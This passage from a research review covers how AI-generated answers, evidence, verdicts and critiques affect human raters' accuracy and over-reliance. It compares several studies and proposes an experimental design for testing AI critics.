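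A more serious complication is that neither assistant could search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two datasets. Raters may therefore have seen wrong suggestions on questions counted as ones the model got right. This could help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of 300 factual questions. That drop alone lowered the overall result by 2.0 points. On the other 3,657 questions, candidate answers raised accuracy by about 1.3 points. But the lack of search cannot explain every loss, because accuracy on the deception questions also fell, by 6.2 points.

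The team also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the results cannot show which kind is better. Both assistants suggested answers instead of pointing out flaws in an existing answer, so neither was a critic.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did not find this kind of loss. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

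The results may differ because Xu and colleagues chose questions on which the model was unsure. People also did poorly on these questions without help, so they had fewer right answers that assistance could change to wrong ones. The more recent study included many questions that models answered confidently but wrongly, and a good explanation for the wrong answer may be harder to resist on those questions.

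### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined which parts of an assistant's output cause over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice and do worse than they would have alone. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Their assistant was a fact-checking model that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was closer to a critic than Sonnet or Gemini were in the later study, because it assessed an existing answer and explained its assessment.

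The team showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 raters each. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, meaning no more than 62% of its repeated attempts agreed on a verdict. Its most common verdict was right for 60.5% of these sentences.

The only help that significantly raised overall accuracy was a list of search results with selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. Where the fact-checker was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. The cases where the fact-checker was wrong were harder for unaided raters, who were right 61.5% of the time. The evidence did no measurable harm in these cases, as raters who had it were right 64.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

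Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and overall they did not do significantly better. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the evidence also led to over-reliance.

The verdict may not fully explain the harm, though. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, did slightly worse than unaided raters, but the differences were not statistically significant. Perhaps people defer mainly when a verdict comes with something that makes it look well founded. Or perhaps the verdict alone does moderate harm, and the groups were too small to detect it reliably.

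Another group saw full arguments for both possible verdicts, which neither helped nor harmed them. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the material because it was twice as long as any other kind of help. The list with both answers to the eating disorder question shows that presenting two sides does not always prevent over-reliance.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all test sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score lowered it. Experienced raters might therefore gain nothing from help that worked well for beginners.

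Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and a vote among raters when it was not. This combination was 91.3% accurate when raters had evidence and 89.3% accurate when they did not, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, before the raters had much practice. With unaided ratings from the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the two-point gain with evidence.

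### A verdict with citations

An AI's verdict can still help reviewers when it is usually right and easy to check, as Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes per debt case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

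The researchers gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI tool. For each requirement, the tool recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", explained why and linked to the relevant quotations or tables in the case files. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. When checking the date of the last payment, for example, students with the tool made 47% fewer errors and were 34% faster.

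The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. This cost little, because the tool was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The figures for Sonnet's candidate answers show how much a model's accuracy matters. Suppose that raters still gained 7.3 points where the model was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong, but that the model was right 90% of the time:

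0.90 × 7.3 − 0.10 × 16.1 = 5.0 points

Overall accuracy would then rise almost as much as it did in the court study, even though raters would still be much worse at correcting the model. With these gains and losses, help raises accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 69% of the time. A higher average is therefore weak evidence that raters can resist wrong advice, and the average will rise as models improve even if raters defer just as much.

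The court study also provides little evidence about rare, serious errors, because only 11 of the reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of these cases and aided students nine. Every aided student saw both the recommendation and the citations, so the study cannot show whether citations alone would have worked as well or better.

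### Judging first and seeing the AI's view afterwards

Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this order with 12 experts who scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. After giving their own scores, the experts saw an AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which produced 26 usable planted errors.

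The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with accurate AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they missed more than half of the planted errors, even though the instructions told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them.

However, the missed errors rarely affected the experts' own scores. Where the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those revisions (about 11 of 312 ratings) moved towards the false score. Committing to a score before seeing the AI's may have protected them, but this is only a guess, because no group saw the AI's scores first. Reluctance to revise could also limit the benefit of good advice, since the experts changed just 17% of their ratings where the AI was accurate.

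### Testing critics directly

The table compares how much each kind of help changed raters' accuracy, where the studies report both figures:

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Partly completed task (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Two answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
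| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |

The pattern gives some support to the idea that evidence raters can check helps them, while a verdict tends to make them defer. The first and last rows fit this idea well, but they come from different tasks, models and raters, and the third row shows that suggested answers are not always harmful. The comparison within the fact-checking study is stronger evidence, because all the groups received parts of the same model's output.

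A critique that points out that a summary has "judges" where the source has "police" gives the rater a passage to look up. But it also implies that the answer is flawed, and a rater in a hurry may accept that without checking. The experiments with critics offer some reassurance. Raters accepted few extra invalid critiques in OpenAI's 2022 study, and people working with CriticGPT removed some of its false claims.

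Those results mostly concern false alarms. The loss that Shi and colleagues found would take a different form with a critic. A rater who reads four small complaints about a program may assume that the critic has checked everything else, and miss a serious bug that they would have found alone. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often aided and unaided raters find the main flaw, looking only at answers where the critic missed it. They would also need sound answers in which the critic hallucinated flaws, to see whether critiques lead raters to reject good work.

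A direct test would randomly assign raters to see different versions of the same critic's output. One group might see only the relevant quotations, another the critique, and a third the critique with an overall verdict, while a control group worked alone. Some raters in each assisted group could record their own judgement before seeing the output. The raters should already have practised the task, because evidence helped people less as they improved.

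Each group would also need the same number of votes per answer. Shi and colleagues found that old data had given their unaided group about seven votes per question on FACTS, while the aided groups had about three. Larger panels tend to be more accurate, so the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of the help until the team removed them.

Testing whether a critic makes raters less likely to find the flaws it misses would require a large sample or a careful choice of answers. If unaided raters find half of these flaws, researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of answers containing them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% of ordinary answers are flawed and the critic misses 40% of those flaws, only 8% of answers contain a flaw the critic misses, so each group would have to make about 4,800 judgements. Researchers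 could avoid most of this work by running the critic beforehand and including more of the answers whose flaws it missed. They would then have to weight the results by how common each kind of answer is in ordinary use.
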